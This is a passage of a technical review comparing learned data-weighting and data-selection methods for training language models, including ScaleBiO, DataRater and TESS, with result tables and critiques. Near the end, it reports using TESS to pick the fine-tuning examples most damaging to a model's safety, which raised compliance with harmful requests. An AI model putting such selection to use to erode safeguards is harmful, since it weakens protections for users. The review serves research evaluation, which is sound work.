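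The validation sets in the usual benchmarks also contain many examples from the rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that this makes tuning artificially easy and makes the methods look more robust than they are in practice. It tests Group DRO, last-layer retraining and other methods with very little data and a validation set that has the same spurious correlation as the training set. MAPLE would probably do poorly in such a test, because it would have to set thousands of weights from a few informative examples.

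Learned weights may be more promising when combined with last-layer retraining. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) first trains the network's features, then learns weights for held-out examples, retraining only the last layer after each weight update. It chooses the weights to lower the worst-group loss on a small set with group labels. Retraining one layer is a convex problem, so the method can use the Hessian to estimate the hypergradient instead of relying on a single training step.

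## Does learned weighting help in training large language models?

Developers train a large language model in two phases. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set, such as instructions with good answers. Example weights lose their effect when a model fits all its training data, but pretraining usually stops far short of that.

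In *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 370 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, or 81 tokens per parameter. Their dataset had 627 billion tokens, so no text had to be repeated. If every batch is new, the model's loss on it is, on average, as high as its loss on unseen text. In *DataRater*, the largest models of Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had one billion parameters and ended with a loss of about 2 per token on held-out text, so they typically gave the correct token a probability of only about 13%.

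The theorems of Zhai and colleagues assume that training error goes to zero, so they don't apply to single-pass pretraining. Even there, the weights can have a limited effect. A large enough model with enough text would learn both Chinese and English under any positive weights, because the context reveals the language. The weights would mainly affect how soon the model learns each language and, if its capacity is limited, how it divides that capacity between them. But if two sources continue the same text differently, the weights also determine what the model predicts.

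Fine-tuning for many epochs on a few thousand examples could reach interpolation. Byrd and Lipton's experiment with BERT is the closest to direct evidence, and there the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. The final fine-tuning runs described below lasted one to three epochs, and the papers don't report whether the models fitted all their training examples. Calian and colleagues discuss interpolation only hypothetically, suggesting that the weights could then even out the noise in the gradients, which would affect the speed of training rather than its result.

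### ScaleBiO and the weighting of sources

The usual hypergradient methods take a lot of computation for a language model. Weighting whole sources, such as a collection of chat logs, can reduce it by leaving only ten or twenty weights to learn, but this ignores differences in quality within a source. A scoring network, like Meta-Weight-Net, can give each text its own weight and also score new texts.

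Another option is to estimate hypergradients with fewer computing resources. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, treat the training procedure as a black box, change one data weight at a time and observe how the trained model changes. Each round of updates needs a separate trained model for every data weight, so the method is much better suited to weighting a few data sources than many individual examples.

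Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ScaleBiO*, combine source weights with a hypergradient that needs only first derivatives. They train two copies of the model. One, $\theta_T$, minimises the weighted training loss $L(w,\theta)$. The other, $\theta_G$, also tries to do well on the clean set, here a sample of the target task. With a penalty $\alpha$, the joint problem is

$$\min_{w,\,\theta_G}\;\max_{\theta_T}\;\; C(\theta_G)+\alpha\big[L(w,\theta_G)-L(w,\theta_T)\big].$$

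A source gains weight if the clean set's guidance lowers the loss on that source by more than the weighted average. The exact hypergradient explains why this works. For large $\alpha$, the two copies differ by about $-\frac1\alpha H^{-1}\nabla C$, and therefore

$$\alpha\big[\ell_i(\theta_G)-\ell_i(\theta_T)\big]\approx-\nabla C^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i .$$

The right-hand side is the exact hypergradient, so the method can subtract two losses instead of inverting the Hessian. The convergence proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which isn't true for language models. Even under this assumption, halving the remaining gradient can take $2^7=128$ times as many steps.

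Pan and colleagues first tried ScaleBiO on GPT-2, with two sources at a time. In one test, 1,000 training examples had proper answers and 9,000 had a full stop in place of the answer. ScaleBiO gave the full-stop examples almost no weight, but deleting all one-character answers would have the same effect. In another test, the training data were half Chinese and half English, and the clean set was 60% Chinese. The weights came close to 60:40, but counting the clean examples would give the same ratio. Matching the clean set's ratio is also not necessarily best in practice. In the comparison by Masiha and colleagues, test loss was lower with almost equal weights than with ScaleBiO's 62:38. These tests show that the algorithm runs as intended, but they are weak evidence that it can find good weights when the right ones are less obvious.

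The larger, harder tests cover instruction following and mathematics. For instruction following, each method chose 10,000 examples from 18 sources. The measure was MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that another model grades from 0 to 10. For mathematics, each method chose 20,000 examples from ten sources, and the tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. LESS selects examples by their estimated influence on the target task, and RHO-LOSS compares each example's loss with that of a reference model.

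| Method | MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench, Qwen-2-7B | MT-Bench, Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, Qwen-2-7B | GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform weights | 6.11 | 6.66 | 5.31 | 53.6% | 65.0% | 56.3% |
| LESS | 6.06 | 7.18 | 7.20 | 52.5% | 71.6% | 57.9% |
| RHO-LOSS | 6.89 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 53.8% | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| ScaleBiO | 7.12 | 7.76 | 7.51 | 56.2% | 74.1% | 59.4% |

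ScaleBiO did best in every column. With Qwen-2.5-32B, it raised the GSM8K score from 78.1% under uniform weights to 87.1%, but LESS and RHO-LOSS ran out of memory at this size, so they have no scores to compare. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 10 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition after training on data selected by ScaleBiO, and 8 after uniform selection.

The learned weights make these gains harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues included nine sources of instructions in languages other than English as irrelevant data, but Gemma's three largest weights went to the Portuguese, Korean and Italian sources, which together received 46%. Uniform weights give the nine irrelevant sources 50% in total, so Gemma's improvement from 5.31 to 7.51 can't come mainly from removing them. For Qwen-2-7B, the weights in the mathematics test were all between 2.9% and 13.2%, not very far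 from the uniform 10%, yet its GSM8K score rose by nine points. The tables have no error bars, and the comparison with uniform weights does not count the computation used to learn the weights.

In the instruction-following test, the weight also concentrated on one source per model, which received 94.5% for Qwen-2-7B and 98.6% for the older GPT-NeoX-20B. The favoured source differed between model families, which Pan and colleagues suspect reflects differences in pretraining data. The weights transferred to some extent within a family. Those learned with Llama-3-8B raised the MT-Bench score of Llama-3-70B from 7.85 to 8.05.

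### DataRater and the choice of pretraining text

Calian and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, train a network that scores individual texts. Their DataRater has 50 million parameters. Within a batch $B$, a text with score $\phi_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_{k\in B}e^{\phi_k}} .$$

Eight language models, each with 400 million parameters, train on the weighted batches. After every two steps, the algorithm measures their loss on held-out text and differentiates back through both steps to update the DataRater. Using four or eight steps instead gave very similar results. The algorithm also restarts the language models from time to time so that the DataRater learns from models at different stages of training.

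The trained DataRater scores the candidate texts, and the final models train with equal weights on all but a fixed share with the lowest scores. The method therefore works by removing data, which changes what the model has to fit, as subsampling did in the experiments on group shifts. The held-out text comes from the same dataset as the training text, so the aim is to speed up learning rather than to correct a distribution shift.

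Calian and colleagues used three datasets: the Pile, which had the least filtering; C4, a web dataset cleaned with handwritten rules; and C4/noclean, a less filtered version of C4. They chose the share to discard by training models with 50 million parameters, and that share was also best for larger models. The table shows results for models with one billion parameters. The last column averages scores on five multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

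| Training data | Share discarded | Loss on the dataset's own validation text | Loss on Wikipedia | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile | none | 2.08 | 2.35 | 45.6% |
| The Pile with DataRater | 75% | 2.03 | 2.24 | 47.7% |
| C4/noclean | none | 1.64 | 3.01 | 41.9% |
| C4/noclean with DataRater | 50% | 1.59 | 2.99 | 42.4% |
| C4 | none | 2.64 | 2.95 | 48.1% |
| C4 with DataRater | 10% | 2.63 | 2.97 | 48.9% |

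The only formal baseline is unfiltered data, but the table also allows a comparison with simple filtering. Using C4, which filters C4/noclean with handwritten rules, raises average accuracy by about six points for the same amount of training, whereas applying the DataRater to C4/noclean raises it by half a point. The comparison is a little unfair to the DataRater, because its objective was to improve prediction of text like C4/noclean, including the poor pages, and it did so.

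On the two less filtered datasets, a model could match the baseline with much less computation, saving up to 46.6% after counting the computation used to score the texts. Training the DataRater took 58.4% as much computation as one run of the billion-parameter model, so at the largest saving, two such runs would save more computation than training the DataRater used.

The DataRater's choices transferred from the 400-million-parameter models to smaller and larger ones, with improvements in 73 of 84 comparisons. But the reduction in loss shrank as models grew. On the Pile's validation text, it was 0.23 at 50 million parameters, 0.09 at 400 million and 0.05 at one billion. A small reduction can still save a lot of computation in a large model, but these experiments don't show how large the reduction would be at the sizes that leading developers use.

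### Weights that follow the model through pretraining

Yu and colleagues do keep the weights during training. Their Data Weighting Model takes eight texts at a time and assigns each a weight that can depend on the other seven. Pretraining has five stages, and all texts have equal weight in the first. Before each later stage, the algorithm holds the language model fixed and updates the weighting model with a one-step lookahead. The language model then trains with the weighting model held fixed. The clean set is LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a broad context.

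The table gives the average accuracy on nine tests, with two worked examples in each prompt. DSIR selects text that resembles Wikipedia and books. QuRating uses a rater trained on the judgements of GPT-3.5.

| Training data | 370 million parameters, equal weights | 370 million, learned weights | 1.3 billion, equal weights | 1.3 billion, learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 30 billion tokens | 45.1% | 46.4% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
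| DSIR, 30 billion tokens | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| QuRating, 30 billion tokens | 48.5% | 48.6% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| Random, 60 billion tokens | not reported | not reported | 51.4% | not reported |

When the training data were selected at random, learned weights raised average scores by about one point. Without worked examples in the prompt, the smaller model's average rose from 44.0% to 45.0%, and about four fifths of that gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Selecting the data with QuRating and weighting them equally helped more, and adding learned weights to that selection brought little further improvement.

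The larger model used weighting models learned with the smaller one, so the weights transferred. Running the weighting model added about 9% to the larger model's training computation. Doubling the random data raised accuracy by 3.8 points, which suggests that 9% more data would add about half a point. At equal computation, the gain on random data would be about 0.6 points rather than 1.1, even before counting the computation used to train the weighting model.

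Yu and colleagues also tested whether the weights need to change during training. Using the first or the last weighting model throughout gave worse final results than updating it in stages. With two stages instead of five, the smaller model's average was 45.3%, almost the same as without weights, while eight stages gave 46.5%. Late in training, the weighting model began giving more weight to texts that require expertise than to those with a good writing style.

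### Why a scoring network can get worse with training

A scoring network would be more useful if it could learn from a small dataset and then select from a much larger one. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, argue that the obvious way to train one, with ScaleBiO's loss, prevents this. Let $\Delta_i=\ell_i(\theta_T)-\ell_i(\theta_G)$ be the amount by which guidance from the clean set lowers the loss on example $i$. With both language models fixed and $S$ as the sum of all the weights, the loss and its gradient are

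$$-\bar\Delta=-\frac1S\sum_i w_i\Delta_i,\qquad \frac{\partial(-\bar\Delta)}{\partial w_i}=-\frac{\Delta_i-\bar\Delta}{S}.$$

This is the constant-score case in Ivanova and Ablin's analysis. If the weights can vary independently, nearly all the weight ends up on the example with the highest $\Delta_i$. The other weights fall towards zero, so they no longer distinguish useful examples from useless ones, and further training makes the selection worse.

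*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found a milder version of this in image classifiers. A single example received between a twentieth and a quarter of the weight in batches of 64 or 256. This made the gradient for the scoring network very noisy, and larger batches reduced the problem. The DataRater also normalises its weights within each batch, but its language models keep changing and restarting, which may stop one text from keeping the highest score.

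The second complaint that Du, Li and Yang make is that ScaleBiO's loss keeps favouring features that are easy to learn, even if they are unreliable on new data. They propose to predict each $\Delta_i$ directly, by minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s(x_i)-\Delta_i\big)^2,$$

where $s(x_i)$ is the network's score. For a linear scorer, they prove that the difference between the squared gradients for an easy and a hard feature shrinks exponentially under this loss but never shrinks under ScaleBiO's.

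The new loss's advantage in practice must come from something other than what the theorem describes, such as avoiding the suppression of weights. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated and have covariances of 0.5 and 0.1 with $\Delta$. Starting from zero, both losses raise the two coefficients in the ratio 5:1 at every step, so both scorers rank the examples identically. The only difference is that the new loss stops the coefficients from growing once they fit.

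Their method, TESS, first trains the two language models with equal weights on the training examples. It then freezes them, computes every $\Delta_i$ and fits the scoring network. Because the weights and the model no longer change together, TESS avoids the instability of joint learning.

In a controlled test, the training set mixed mathematics problems with harmful conversations, and the clean set contained 100 refusals of harmful requests. The scorer had to rank the harmful conversations last. With ScaleBiO's loss, accuracy rose and then fell to about 60%. TESS reached 98.6%, and 98.0% on new examples. TESS's success proves little because mathematics problems are easy to tell from harmful conversations, but ScaleBiO's loss has a serious problem if it fails on such an easy task.

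For a more realistic test, Du, Li and Yang fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on examples from Tulu V2, a collection of 197,000 instructions. They trained the scoring networks on 50,000 of those instructions. The second target task, Codex, consists of short programming problems. RDS+ is another fixed rule for ranking examples by relevance to the target.

| Selection method | GSM8K | Codex | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
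| Random | 15.2% | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| ScaleBiO, one weight per example | 17.1% | 26.4% | 21.7% |
| ScaleBiO's loss, scoring network | 18.4% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| LESS | 21.3% | 26.6% | 23.9% |
| RDS+ | 20.9% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| TESS | 23.9% | 29.1% | 26.5% |

ScaleBiO's per-example weights were hardly better than random selection and did worse than both fixed rules. Pan and colleagues had found that ScaleBiO did better than LESS, but they used one weight per data source. Using one weight per example leaves far more room for the race described above.

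TESS also transferred to other datasets and larger models. In these tests, each method selected the 1,000 examples it scored as most damaging to a model's safety, and a method did better if the model fine-tuned on them complied with more harmful requests. On average, models complied with 29% of requests after random selection, 54% after TESS, and 49% when TESS had learned its scores on a different dataset. The networks trained with ScaleBiO's loss did worse than random selection when they scored a dataset other than the one they were trained on.

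When TESS selected data for a 7-billion-parameter model using scores learned on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the harmful-response rate was 78% of the rate achieved with scores learned on the larger model itself. Random selection achieves about half of the larger model's rate with its own scores, so the smaller model's scores kept only 57% of the improvement over random selection.

### Overfitting the target examples

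None of these experiments compares the loss on the clean set with the loss on new examples of the same task, which would measure overfitting to the clean set directly. Du, Li and Yang report a gap between seen and unseen data, but it concerns the training examples that the network scores, not the clean set.

The risk differs between the methods. ScaleBiO learned 18 source weights against 1,200 clean examples. The weights sum to 1, so only 17 are free. With 8 bits for each, the earlier counting bound limits the gap in error rate to about 0.20, compared with 0.91 for Meta-Weight-Net. But ScaleBiO's clean set was unusually close to the test, because Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 write it using examples from MT-Bench as patterns.

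The DataRater has far more parameters, but it had a large supply of held-out text, and its final models improved on separate validation text. When Yu and colleagues replaced LAMBADA with held-out pretraining text as the clean set, the smaller model's average fell from 46.4% to 46.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on LAMBADA.

Overfitting is most likely in TESS's programming test, which had only 16 target examples. TESS beat random selection there by an average of 1.1 points, which is fewer than two of the 148 test problems, compared with almost nine points on GSM8K.
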